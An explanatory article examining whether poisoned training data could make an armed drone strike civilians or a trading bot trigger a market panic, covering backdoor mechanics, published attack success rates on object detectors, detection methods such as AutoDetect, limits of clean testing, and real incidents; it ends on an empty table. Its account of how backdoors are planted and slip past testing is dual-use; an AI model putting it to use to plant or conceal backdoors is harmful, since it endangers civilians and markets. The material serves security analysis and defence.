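# Data poisoning used to make an autonomous drone attack civilians or a trading bot cause market panic

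## What are the two scenarios, and is "poisoning" the right word for them?

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns, so that the trained model misbehaves. Security writers have imagined bad data leading an armed autonomous drone to attack civilians, or trading software to sell until a market panics. Versions of both scenarios appeared in a July 2019 study by the Finnish security company F-Secure and its partners in SHERPA, an EU-funded research project. According to CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, SHERPA studied how "smart information systems", meaning AI combined with big-data analytics, affect ethics and human rights. Andrew Patel, a researcher at F-Secure, the project's technical partner, wrote in *Security Issues, Dangers, And Implications of Smart Information Systems* (2019) that the study described the technology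 of the day with a little extrapolation.

*Adversarial Attacks Against AI* (Patel, 2019), which reports the study's findings on attacks, describes the drone scenario in a single sentence. An attacker manipulates a reinforcement learning model, which has learned by trial and reward which action to take in a given situation. Military drones controlled by the model then attack "a series of unintended targets", destroying property, causing deaths and escalating a conflict. Patel did not mention civilians, and "unintended targets" could also include a friendly convoy.

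The market scenario is slower. Over a long period, an attacker publishes and promotes social media messages designed to fool sentiment classifiers, models that score text as good or bad news. Some trading algorithms (programs that place market orders automatically) rely on these scores. One or more prominent algorithms then make bad trades, and their owners lose money. Patel added "a possible downturn in the market", which is much milder than a panic.

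Neither scenario involves corrupted training data. Patel reserved "integrity attack" for tampering with the data a model learns from. He used "availability attack" for altering an input so that the model gives a wrong answer but a person notices nothing, and he applied this term to both the drones and the trading algorithms. He noted that the attacker may want much the same thing with either kind of attack, but the techniques differ: "poisoning the model vs. crafting the inputs". In his own, much milder example of poisoning, fake accounts train a browser's autocomplete to suggest the word "fraud" after a company's name.

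Patel's labels can mislead readers who go on to the technical literature, because the US standards agency NIST (2025) uses the same words differently. NIST defines an availability attack as one that keeps users from getting timely and reliable service, and it classifies crafted inputs as integrity violations. It is safer to classify an attack by when it happens than by its label. NIST places poisoning in the training stage and crafted inputs in the deployment stage, after the model has finished learning. By that test, "poisoning" is the wrong word for both SHERPA scenarios, although one could construct a poisoned version of each.

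### The terms

The 2025 survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* distinguishes attacks that make a model worse at everything from attacks that cause only particular errors. A weapon's buyer would probably notice the first kind in testing, but a model that fails only on one type of target is harder to catch.

A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model learns from poisoned data, is the hardest kind of poisoning to catch. *Does Reasoning Mitigate Backdoor Attacks?* (2026) defines a backdoored model as one that produces the attacker's chosen output when a particular signal, the trigger, is present and behaves normally otherwise. Ordinary testing therefore reveals little, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. But according to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the later input. Someone has to corrupt the data set and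 then get the trigger in front of the drone's camera or into the trading bot's news feed.

Researchers usually judge a backdoor by two numbers. For models that sort inputs into classes, *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) gives the standard pair. The attack success rate is the share of inputs containing the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, and clean accuracy is the model's performance on unmodified inputs. A dangerous backdoor scores high on both. Studies of other systems define attack success differently, so rates from different studies are often not comparable. Another measure is the poisoned fraction of the training set, ε = M/N, where M is the number of poisoned examples and N is the total, normally much larger than M. For example, 500 poisoned images in a set of 100,000 would give ε = 0.005, or half a percent. In "clean-label" attacks, every poisoned example keeps its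 correct label, so a person who checks only the labels will find nothing wrong.

Attacks on a finished model take two forms, which writers on the subject often treat as one. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered so that a normally trained model misreads it. A fabricated input is false, but the model may read it correctly. When hackers put a false report on a news agency's Twitter account in 2013, a program that classified it as bad news had interpreted the words correctly. Better language understanding would help against adversarial examples, but it would not by itself help against fabricated inputs, because the system needs some way to check whether a report is true.

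| Term | Meaning | Drone example | Trading example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | Deliberate corruption of the data from which a model learns | Falsified training images teach a model to confuse civilian and military trucks | Falsified records enter the archive of news and prices on which a model trains |
| Backdoor | Hidden behaviour, learned from poisoned data, that appears only with a chosen signal | The model labels vehicles correctly until the signal comes into view | The model scores news sensibly until the signal appears in a text |
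| Trigger | The signal that sets off a backdoor | A visual pattern in the scene | A phrase in a news item |
| Adversarial example | An input altered so that a normally trained model misreads it | An altered surface leads a sound model to label a bus as an armoured vehicle | An altered post leads a sound model to score neutral news as bad |
| Fabricated input | False information given to a system already in use | A false position signal | An invented report of a disaster |

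Usage in the field is looser than in the table. *Adversarial Attacks*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, gives "poisoning" as an example of deceptive input in a sentence about attacks during development or deployment. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) goes further and extends data poisoning to "training or inference data", where inference is the stage when a finished model is in use. It attributes this wording to NIST, but NIST's 2025 text limits poisoning to the training stage.

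One reason the meaning of "poisoning" has drifted is that many systems built on language models now look up documents in a database before they answer, and a false document there can do damage for months, much as a corrupted training example can. But the document doesn't change the model, and the harm stops once someone deletes it. A model trained on poisoned data stays faulty, in every copy, until its developers repair or replace it. A poisoner also needs access to data long before the attack and may not know where the model will be used, while someone planting a false report only needs to get it into the feed on the day. These differences are good reasons to reserve "poisoning" for corrupted training data and call the false document a fabricated input.

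### From camera image to strike

An armed drone with autonomous targeting goes from camera images to a strike in several steps. An object detector, a model that finds and labels things in an image, marks each vehicle or person and attaches a label with a confidence score. Tracking software follows the marked object from one image to the next, and another program checks the label against the kinds of target the mission allows. Then a human operator approves the strike, or the software proceeds alone. Poisoned data enter this process well before the flight, when engineers train the detector or adapt a model that somebody else trained. Adversarial examples enter through the camera, as altered objects in the scene. Fabricated inputs arrive through the drone's other channels, such as satellite positioning or reports from other sensors. SHERPA's drones had a simpler design, at least as described,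 in which one reinforcement learning model receives the state of the surroundings and outputs an action. Such a design need not produce a label that an operator could question.

A wrong label can pass through such a chain uncorrected even when the chain includes a person. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reconstructed two accidents with the US Patriot air defence system during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. On 24 March, the Patriot's automation mistook a British Tornado aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. A separate identification system, which should have marked the aircraft as friendly, performed badly. The human operator accepted the machine's label and authorised the shot, which killed the crew.

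In the second accident, on 2 April, a Patriot battery registered an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference, according to Scharre's CNAS report. The operators did not know that the track was false. One of them brought the battery to "ready", apparently without realising that in its current mode it would then fire by itself, and the interceptor hit a US Navy fighter and killed the pilot. No enemy had fed false data to the Patriot on either day. But the Tornado was shot down because the system mislabelled a real object, which is the kind of error that a poisoned model or an adversarial example would produce, and the false track on 2 April had the same effect as a fabricated input.

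### From news to order

A trading program that acts on news reads a feed of text, which may include agency reports, company announcements and social media posts. A sentiment classifier scores each item as good or bad for a company or for the market. The program combines the scores with current prices, and a rule or a second model uses the result to decide how much to buy or sell. Preset limits cap the size of the order before it goes to the exchange. In a trading agent, a newer kind of trading algorithm, a large language model handles the middle steps by reading the news and market data and deciding what to buy or sell. Poisoned data enter when developers train the classifier or the language model on past texts and prices. Adversarial examples and fabricated inputs enter through the feed, and if the feed includes social media, anyone with an account can add to it. The programs also use prices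 as input, so one program's mistaken sale becomes part of the market data that other programs read.

People have less chance to intervene in the trading chain than they had in the Patriot's. Scharre observed that people supervise the stock market in principle, but that high-frequency trading algorithms can do a great deal of damage before anyone corrects them.

The two entry points overlap when a system is regularly retrained. Patel described anomaly detection systems, such as those for card fraud, whose operators periodically retrain them on newly collected data. An attacker who keeps feeding in misleading data can slowly shift what the system treats as normal. A trading model retrained on recent news would be vulnerable to the same attack, and a fabricated report that entered as an input in spring could be part of a poisoned training set by autumn.

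Some warnings do concern trading models poisoned in the strict sense. The Ukrainian Week's *Data poisoning*, a magazine article mostly about Russian and Chinese propaganda in chatbots, suggests that language models trained on falsified financial data could produce misleading market analyses and set off volatility. Like SHERPA's scenario, this is an informed guess that isn't based on an actual event.

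### Other early warnings

Scharre compared autonomous weapons with the "flash crash" in 2016, before SHERPA paired drones with markets. In that crash, on 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index lost nearly 10 percent within minutes, and automated trading at least made the fall worse. His argument rested on uniformity and speed. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake at once, but a fleet of identical machines could. He warned that such a failure could cause significant civilian casualties, kill large numbers of troops on the weapons' own side or unintentionally escalate a crisis. He listed hacking, "spoofing" (sending false data) and exploiting a machine's predictable habits among the ways an enemy might cause it. He also pointed out that exchanges have circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far too fast, while war has no referee to call a halt. In Foreign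 Policy (2018) he called the military counterpart of a flash crash a "flash war".

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues took up Scharre's point about uniformity. If one server controls many robots, or many robots run the same model and meet the same stimulus, a single attack could make them all fail together. As a worst case, they described an attack on a server that directs autonomous weapons, which could lead to "large-scale friendly fire or civilian targeting". They did not tie this case to poisoned data, and an ordinary break-in at the server would fit it equally well. They defined data poisoning, separately from adversarial examples, as an unsolved weakness of AI, but the targets they imagined for backdoors planted this way were consumer products.

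*Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security* (Bazarkina and Pashentsev, 2019), which appeared early that year, a few months before the SHERPA study, examined how terrorists and other hostile actors might use AI. Bazarkina and Pashentsev wrote that deepfakes, realistic fake videos or voices made with AI, could "provoke financial panic and trade or hot wars". They also expected terrorists to use commercial drones to deliver explosives. Neither attack needs a corrupted model, because the deepfakes deceive the public and the drone does what its operator wants. The article therefore supports the fear of market panic only in the broad sense that false information can influence shareholders.

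*Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, an undated article by Elie Alhajjar of the US Army Cyber Institute, opens with imagined machine errors, including a system that mistakes students in satellite images of a schoolyard for moving tanks. Alhajjar wrote it for AFCEA, a US association of military communications specialists. He offers the schoolyard as a thought experiment and cites no test in which a model made that mistake. He goes on to discuss adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause such errors. His nearly identical text for NATO readers, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2022), keeps another of the imagined errors, an autonomous weapon that mistakes friendly vehicles for enemy ones, but leaves out the schoolchildren.

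Patel and his colleagues had not heard of any real-world cases in 2019 either. He wrote that all attacks using crafted inputs against image classifiers, language models and reinforcement learning agents had been "purely academic in nature". F-Secure's publicity piece *5 adversarial AI attacks that show machines have more to fear* went further and called the drone attack "likely possible today", because the same processes work against a video game. Video games are weak support for that claim. Patel's reinforcement learning examples were a program that misses the ball in Pong and one that runs on the spot in Super Mario, and in both the attacker changes the states that the program receives. Someone attacking a drone would have to break into its sensor data or alter a real landscape as the camera sees it from the air, in changing light and at changing distances.

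By contrast, tampering with the data systems learn from was already a business in 2019. Patel described an industry that sold fake ratings, fake followers and manipulated search suggestions to customers who wanted to sell apps or fill restaurants. These services corrupt what recommendation systems learn about their users.

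## How could poisoned training data make a drone mistake civilians for targets?

An object detector learns what a military truck looks like from labelled examples, not from a definition written by a programmer. Developers show it thousands of images in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labelled it, and the detector learns which visual features go with each label. Anyone who can change enough of those labels can change what the detector treats as a military truck.

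### How a detector learns

Training repeats a short cycle many times. The training program compares the detector's boxes and labels for an image with the human annotations and computes the loss, a number that grows with the size of the errors. According to *DETOUR* (2026), a paper on attacks against detectors, the loss is typically the sum of two parts, one for wrong classes and one for boxes with the wrong position or size. The program then calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters would affect the loss, and adjusts each one slightly to lower the loss.

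Training teaches the detector to match the annotations, even when they are wrong. If an annotation marks a civilian truck as military, the answer "civilian" raises the loss, so training pushes the detector towards "military". A few random mistakes do little harm, because correct labels on similar trucks outweigh them. Mistakes are more dangerous when the wrong label always comes with the same visual signal, because the detector can then lower its loss by learning a backdoor, which is to answer "military" whenever the signal appears.

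Few developers label everything themselves. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, write that military developers are adopting open data sets and pre-trained models, because working without them is very slow and sometimes impossible. MS COCO, a popular public data set, has 328,000 images and 2.5 million labelled objects, and hardly any user could recheck them all by hand. (Whether an attacker could get at the data behind a real weapon is a separate question.)

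### A hidden rule beside the ordinary one

Training tries to minimise the average loss over the whole set. With a poisoned fraction ε = M/N, that average splits into two parts:

L(θ) = (1 − ε) · L_clean(θ) + ε · L_poisoned(θ)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters. L_clean is the average loss on the untouched images, measured against their correct labels, and L_poisoned is the average loss on the poisoned images, measured against the attacker's labels. *Backdoor Learning*, a survey by Li, Jiang and colleagues (2020), weights the clean loss by 1 and the poisoned loss by λ. For an attacker who can only insert data, λ is M/(N − M), the ratio of poisoned to clean images. The survey also adds a term for how easily someone could spot the poisoned images, which stealthier attackers also try to keep small.

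An example with invented losses shows how this sum affects training. ε is again 0.005, or 500 poisoned images in 100,000. A detector that has learned only the ordinary rule might have a loss of 0.10 on the clean images and 4.0 on the poisoned ones, where it confidently gives the "wrong" answer. Its total is 0.995 × 0.10 + 0.005 × 4.0, or about 0.120. A detector that calls every civilian truck military would match the attacker's labels but do badly on the clean images. If its clean loss were 0.50, its total would be about 0.498. A detector that follows the ordinary rule on ordinary images and the attacker's rule when the trigger is present might have losses of 0.10 and 0.05, for a total of just under 0.100. Training favours this detector because its total is the lowest of the three.

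The backdoored detector stays accurate on clean images because the two losses in the sum are computed on different images. The trigger never appears in the clean images, so they don't contradict the attacker's rule, and a model with enough parameters can lower both losses at once. *SpikeTimer* (2026), which uses backdoors to mark copyright, describes the result as two separate pathways through the network, one for clean inputs and one for inputs with the trigger.

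All this assumes that the detector can distinguish the poisoned images from the clean ones. If it doesn't detect the trigger, it is training on similar civilian trucks with contradictory labels, and reducing the loss on one set raises it on the other. The detector then becomes less accurate overall, with a weak backdoor or none.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) calculates how much poisoning changes clean accuracy in a case simple enough to solve exactly, a single artificial neuron that separates two classes. When the poisoned fraction is small, the change is proportional to the square of that fraction. Halving the fraction cuts the damage to about a quarter, and at half a percent the damage is barely visible. Poisoning shifts the results for each class in direct proportion to the fraction, but the two shifts cancel in the average. If the attacker relabels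 civilian vehicles as military, errors rise slightly among civilian vehicles, even without the trigger, and fall slightly among military ones. Someone testing the weapon therefore has a somewhat better chance of noticing the poisoning by looking at each class separately than by looking only at the overall score.

Their paper also compares neurons that adapt their features to the data, as modern networks do, with simpler models whose features are fixed. An attacker using a hundredth as many poisoned examples needs a trigger ten times as strong against the simpler model, but only about three times as strong against the adaptive one. Safety audits based on simple models may therefore underestimate the risk.

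Researchers have not settled how few poisoned examples are enough. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that one can be enough in certain simple models, without significantly affecting the ordinary task. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023) derives a trade-off in which a large poisoned share harms performance on clean data, while a small one leaves the backdoor weak. Neither paper analyzes object detectors, which have to locate and name several things in one image.

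### Which errors endanger civilians

A poisoned detector can report an object that isn't there, miss a real one, or assign a real one to the wrong class. The last error is the most direct danger to civilians. If the detector labels a civilian truck as a military one, the tracking software can follow it because it is a real vehicle, and the label passes the check against the mission's permitted targets. An operator sees a truck marked "military truck" on the screen, which may look right from a distance.

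If poisoned data makes the detector report a tank that does not exist, a strike on it could still kill people in the street where the software placed it, although an operator has a better chance of noticing an empty box. Poisoned data can also make the detector miss real objects. Most enemies would probably want a backdoor that hides military vehicles from attack, but hiding a civilian puts that person in danger if the system relies on detecting people near a target to hold fire.

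In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) planted all three kinds of error in two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3, trained on public collections of everyday photographs. False objects were the easiest to produce. With 10 percent of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded in 95 to 98 percent of attempts. With 20 percent poisoned, attempts to make people vanish succeeded 55 to 80 percent of the time. With 30 percent poisoned, attempts to change an object's class succeeded 59 to 88 percent of the time when the trigger was next to the object, and 47 to 76 percent of the time when one trigger had to change the class of everything in the image.

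A false object was the easiest error to plant because the detector only has to memorise the trigger. To drop a real object, the detector has to let the trigger cancel the object's own features, and to relabel a whole scene, it has to connect the trigger with objects elsewhere in the image. The error that most directly endangers civilians was therefore harder to plant than a false object.

The class-change attack was also the least durable. Chan and colleagues then trained their poisoned detectors on clean images from another data set, as a developer would when adapting a downloaded model. False objects still appeared in more than 90 percent of attempts, and people still vanished in 51 to 63 percent, but class changes fell to between 14 and 18 percent. The rate varied widely by class, with 38 percent of cars still labeled as people, compared with 5 percent of television sets. Chan and colleagues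 attribute the difference to how similarly the two data sets depict each class. A developer who adapts a poisoned vehicle detector to more pictures of similar vehicles might therefore remove less of the backdoor than the average suggests.

### The test on military vehicles

In all of these experiments, the attacker chose an everyday class, usually "person". Liezenga and colleagues tested attacks in which the chosen class was a military target. Lacking a suitable public data set, they built their own, MilCivVeh, from images available online. It has 1,456 images with 2,438 labelled objects in three classes: civilian cars, military trucks and military tanks.

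They adapted the version of the BadDet attack in which one trigger changes the class of everything in the image. In each poisoned training image, they inserted a visible trigger and relabelled every object as a military truck. They then trained two detectors that other developers had pre-trained, YOLOv3 and the newer YOLOv10, on datasets with different shares of poisoned images. Each range in the table covers nine trigger sizes. The F1 score, measured on clean test images, combines the share of the detector's labels that are right with the share of objects it finds.

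| Detector | Share of training images poisoned | F1 score on clean images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | 94.2% | – |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 77.4–86.0% | 17.3–28.9% |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 62.0–75.1% | 35.0–52.2% |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | 94.9% | – |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 87.9–92.2% | 5.2–10.0% |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 79.9–86.1% | 17.3–39.4% |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 64.6–76.7% | 37.1–49.5% |

This works poorly as a covert attack. With a fifth of the data poisoned, the trigger worked at most one time in ten. With two-fifths poisoned, it worked about half the time at best, but the detector lost 18 to 32 points of its F1 score, which a buyer would notice when testing it on correctly labelled images. The results also varied with trigger size in no clear pattern, so an attacker would have to find a good setting by trial and error. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that an enemy would have the chance to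 do that unnoticed.

Even these success rates may overstate the backdoor's effect. The poisoned detectors also labelled many vehicles as military trucks in images without the trigger, often at a similar or higher rate than in images with it. A detector that simply labels too many vehicles as military trucks would still get a respectable attack success rate. A clean backdoor requires the detector to reliably separate poisoned images from clean ones. These detectors seem not to have done so, and therefore learned to mislabel vehicles whether or not the trigger was present. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the wrong labels in the training data caused the errors more than the trigger did, but they leave the question open.

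A detector that wrongly labels many kinds of objects as military trucks is more dangerous to civilians than one with a backdoor, because no enemy has to be present to trigger the error. But ordinary testing would expose it long before the drone flew. The success rate is also a poor measure of the danger to civilians because it counts both tanks and civilian cars mislabelled as trucks, and only the second error makes a civilian a target.

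Liezenga and colleagues chose a visible trigger because they consider invisible image noise unrealistic in a military setting. Many published attacks add faint noise to an image after the camera has taken it. To do this to a weapon, an attacker would have to break into the imaging equipment or the data link, which armed forces protect with strict security measures. A physical object in the scene needs no such access. Their objection is sound for live camera images but weaker for training images, because an attacker could add noise to a public data set before any army downloads it. The study ends with a warning about such attacks. Subtle changes to a small share of the training data, with every label left correct, have compromised some image classifiers, and Liezenga and colleagues expect much greater risks if someone applies that method to detectors.

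The experiment has other limits, most of which the researchers acknowledge. The data set is small, the vehicles fill much of the picture, and most of the photographs were taken from ground level, whereas a drone looks down. The researchers also inserted the trigger digitally in both the training and test images, so they did not test how the detectors would respond to a physical trigger outdoors.

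### Why other studies report higher rates

*Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys research in which far stronger results are common. BadNets, the best-known early attack on image classifiers, had near-perfect success with only a few relabelled training images and left the model's accuracy on clean images almost unchanged. Later attacks that kept the correct labels also had high success rates when only a very small share of the training data was poisoned. The survey also describes an early attack on image segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel, that rarely worked. Physical triggers can be highly effective, but their success depends on where they are placed, the viewing angle and the image quality.

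The military study falls near the bottom of this range, only partly because detectors are difficult to attack. In *ODPure*, a 2026 paper proposing a defence, Zeng, Duan and colleagues poisoned 10 to 30 percent of the training images and changed the class of objects in 88 to 95 percent of attempts. They used YOLO and Faster R-CNN detectors, as the military study did, but trained them on much larger sets of everyday images. Liezenga and colleagues had fewer than 1,500 images in total and used the BadDet variant with the lowest average success in the original paper. Their figures are better read as the result of a crude attack with little data than as a limit on what a capable enemy could do.

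A detector can also fail almost completely on one class while its overall score barely changes. In one test by Zeng and colleagues, people vanished from the detector's output in 99.9 percent of attempts, but its mean average precision, the standard overall score, fell only from 54.0 to 52.4 percent. This score is an average over all classes, so losing one of the 80 classes in the usual form of MS COCO would lower it by at most 1.25 points, while losing one of the three in MilCivVeh could lower it by up to 33. A backdoor is therefore harder to notice from the overall score in a military detector with a long list of vehicle types than in one with a short list.

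Several teams have tested backdoored detectors outdoors. *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (Doan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) shows real-world video in which a detector labels cars as motorcycles. Labelling a civilian car as a military truck would be the same kind of error, though both classes in the video are harmless. *Physical Backdoor* (Yin and colleagues, 2024) reports attacks on thermal infrared detectors with success rates of up to 98.2 percent on standard data sets and 98.4 percent with a real camera at a road junction and a car park. *Comprehensive evaluation of cloaking backdoor attacks* (2025) uses about 11,800 real-world images and video frames to study detectors that fail to detect a person. *Phantom*, a paper from the 2026 CVPR computer vision conference, reports all three kinds of error, including in physical settings, with normal performance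 on clean inputs.

These numbers deserve some caution, because the "up to" figures come from the best of many conditions and the researchers controlled the training data, the trigger and the scene. *BadDet+* (2026), which presents a stronger attack of its own, concludes that earlier class-change and disappearance attacks had limited effectiveness in practice. None of the outdoor tests involved an armed drone or a military target class, but they do show that backdoors in detectors can work without anyone editing the image file.

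### Finding the poisoned images

The second half of the TNO study examines whether a developer could find the poisoned images before training. The researchers developed a method called AutoDetect, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs makes larger errors when rebuilding unfamiliar patterns than when rebuilding ordinary scenes. AutoDetect measures the error in every small region of an image and flags the image if the largest error is unusually high compared with those in clean images.

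Liezenga and colleagues tested AutoDetect and several existing methods on sets in which every image appeared twice, once clean and once with a trigger. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that the method rates a randomly chosen poisoned image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect method scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5.

| Method | What it was designed for | MS COCO | MilCivVeh | VOC2007 |
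|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDetect | Finding poisoned images | 0.965 | 0.941 | 0.970 |
| TRACE | Finding triggers when the detector is in use | 0.924 | – | 0.939 |
| PAD | Locating and removing hostile patterns | 0.633 | 0.902 | 0.725 |
| PaDiM | Finding defects in factory products | 0.637 | 0.538 | 0.555 |
| CFA, EfficientAD, PatchCore | Finding defects in factory products | about 0.5 | – | – |

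The TRACE figures come from its developers and apply to a YOLO detector, so the comparison with AutoDetect is approximate. The factory methods failed because they work only where every clean image looks nearly the same, such as a row of identical bottles, and street scenes or battlefields vary too much. Methods from image classification have a similar problem because most of them assume one label per image, according to *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026), and an image with several objects breaks that assumption.

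AutoDetect needs no access to the detector, and its autoencoder worked on military images even though it was trained only on MS COCO. It needs some images known to be clean to set its baseline. For MilCivVeh, 99 were enough, and a person could check that many by hand in an afternoon.

AutoDetect's main weakness is that its score depends heavily on the trigger, and for some triggers the score fell almost to the level of guessing. Liezenga and colleagues question whether those triggers could poison a detector well enough to matter, but their own attack results suggest they could. One of the triggers that AutoDetect could hardly find had the highest success rate of all against YOLOv10 at a poisoned share of 30 percent.

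A high score on a half-poisoned test set is also less impressive when poisoned images are rare. On VOC2007, AutoDetect classified 95 percent of images correctly. Suppose it were equally accurate on clean and poisoned images in a set of 100,000, of which 500 were poisoned. It would catch 475 of the 500 but also flag 4,975 clean images, so fewer than one flagged image in ten would be poisoned. A developer could discard every flagged image and lose only about 5 percent of the data. The risk from the 25 poisoned images left over is harder to judge, because nobody knows how few are enough to plant a backdoor in a detector of this kind. The most helpful experiment would be to train a detector on the filtered data and check whether the backdoor is gone, but the study did not include it.

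### What 10,000 clean test images prove

If no one catches the poisoned images, the next chance to find the problem is to test the finished detector. Suppose a buyer runs it on 10,000 trigger-free images of civilian vehicles, and it never labels one as military. This is a generous assumption, since even the unpoisoned detectors in the TNO study made errors.

Statisticians have a shortcut for such results called the rule of three. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

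(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

With n = 10,000, the buyer can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate on ordinary images is below about 3 in 10,000. This rules out a detector like those Liezenga and colleagues produced with 30 or 40 percent poisoning, which made many errors on clean images.

Even for ordinary images, the bound holds only if the trials are independent and the test images resemble what the drone will see. If 10,000 video frames from one flight show the same few dozen vehicles, as they may, n is closer to a few dozen. A result from a test range in summer is weak evidence about how the drone will perform in a town in winter. And an error rate of 3 in 10,000 still allows many mistakes by a weapon in wide use. A fleet that scanned a million civilian vehicles could mislabel up to 300 of them and still be consistent with the test.

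The test on clean images provides no evidence about the backdoor because none of the images contain the trigger. With n = 0 triggered trials, the chance of seeing no failures is 1 whatever the failure rate p is. A detector that mislabels every civilian vehicle bearing the trigger would be as likely to pass as one without a backdoor. Testing another hundred thousand clean images would tighten the bound on the failure rate for clean images, but not for images with the trigger.

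The test can show that any trigger is rare in scenes like the tested ones, but an attacker decides how often it appears in the field. Suppose a fraction q of ordinary scenes happened to contain the trigger, and the backdoor worked 90 percent of the time. The overall failure rate would be about 0.9q, and the test result would mean that q is at most roughly 1 in 3,000. An attacker who places the trigger on every vehicle in a convoy raises q to 1 for that convoy, and the failure rate there rises to 90 percent.

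A buyer would need very few test images to detect a backdoor, but choosing the right ones is difficult. With 30 percent of the training data poisoned, the highest success rate for a backdoor against YOLOv3 was only 28.9 percent. Even at that rate, a buyer who knew the trigger and tried it on ten civilian vehicles would have about a 3 percent chance (0.711¹⁰) of seeing no failure.

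## Has this happened to a drone, and what would an attacker need?

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly traced a drone strike on civilians to poisoned training data. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), Hershkovitz (2026) wrote that data poisoning "is no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but none of the four prominent cases in the memorandum involves a weapon. They are Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which users taught to misbehave in 2016; manipulation of Wikipedia and of LAION, a public collection of captioned images; the Pravda network, a Russian-linked operation whose content can end up in chatbots' training data; and a 2018 research study on models that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

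The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a poisoned model looks like any other model. To find the poisoning, investigators would need the model, its training data and a reason to suspect tampering, and armed forces rarely publish such inquiries. Investigators could easily mistake an error caused by a backdoor for an ordinary misidentification.

There have also been few opportunities for such an attack. *The Weaponization of Computer Vision* (Garcia and Katirai, 2026) cites a 2025 press report that AI-powered autonomous drones are carrying out lethal operations in Ukraine. Their autonomy is usually limited. In the use published accounts describe most often, a pilot picks the target on a video screen, and software keeps the drone pointed at it for the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link. The pilot has already decided what to hit, so it matters less whether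 the software can tell a bus from a troop carrier. There is less evidence of drones choosing their own targets. A UN panel of experts reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can attack without a data link, against retreating fighters. The panel did not establish that a drone had selected a target by itself or killed anyone.

### The nearest real events

On 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bombing at Kabul airport, a US drone fired a missile at a white Toyota in a residential courtyard in the city, killing ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation. US personnel had watched the car for about eight hours and believed he was preparing another bombing, but the containers they saw him load probably held water. The US Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed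 execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. The strike team also missed a child who was visible in the video two minutes before the launch.

This outcome matches the one in the poisoning scenario, but no attacker caused it. People misread accurate camera images, and nobody had tampered with any data.

Software played a larger part in Gaza, according to *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024), a paper from the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation. They write that Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three Israeli systems that use personal data to help select targets, facilitated a significant civilian death toll. They blame faulty data and error-prone predictions, and do not allege that anyone corrupted the data on purpose.

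False navigation signals, by contrast, are a deliberate attack and have sent many armed drones off course. A satellite-positioning receiver works out where it is from the arrival times of radio signals. These travel at the speed of light, so a timing error of one microsecond corresponds to about 300 metres. A transmitter that imitates the satellites can use such errors to gradually steer a drone off course. Ukraine uses these transmitters, along with plain jamming, against the Shahed-type attack drones that Russia launches at its cities. After a raid by 188 drones in November 2024, Ukraine's air force reported that it had lost track of about half of them, probably because of electronic warfare, and that five had headed for Belarus.

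A diverted drone still carries its warhead and can hit anyone, so these cases are the closest to the "unintended targets" in Patel's scenario. But a false position is a fabricated input, not poisoned training data. An ordinary Shahed flies to coordinates entered before launch and has no object detector to poison. The deception also works only within range of the transmitter, whereas a backdoor would be in every copy of the model.

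### The umbrella experiment

Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, have used umbrellas printed with computed patterns to mislead drones that follow a person by camera (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025). They presented the paper, *FlyTrap*, at the NDSS security conference in February 2026.

Such a drone draws a box around the person in its camera image and moves to keep the box the same size. When the box shrinks, the drone reacts as if the person were walking away, and flies closer. The pattern makes the tracking model shrink its box to a small part of the umbrella. Apparent size is inversely proportional to distance, so if the box shrinks to a fraction s of its proper size, a drone set to follow at distance d will close in to s × d. With s = 0.5, a drone set to follow at 12 metres stops at 6. To pull the drone all the way in, the pattern has to make the box shrink further as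 the drone approaches.

When Xie and colleagues knew the tracking model's details, all their patterns brought the drone within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in every trial. Only the patterns designed for continued shrinking brought it within half a metre, and they did so every time. For safety, a person carried the drone towards the umbrella in these trials instead of letting it fly.

They then flew three consumer drones whose software they could not inspect, ten times each. Only one of the umbrella designs worked on them.

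| Drone | Following distance at the start | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
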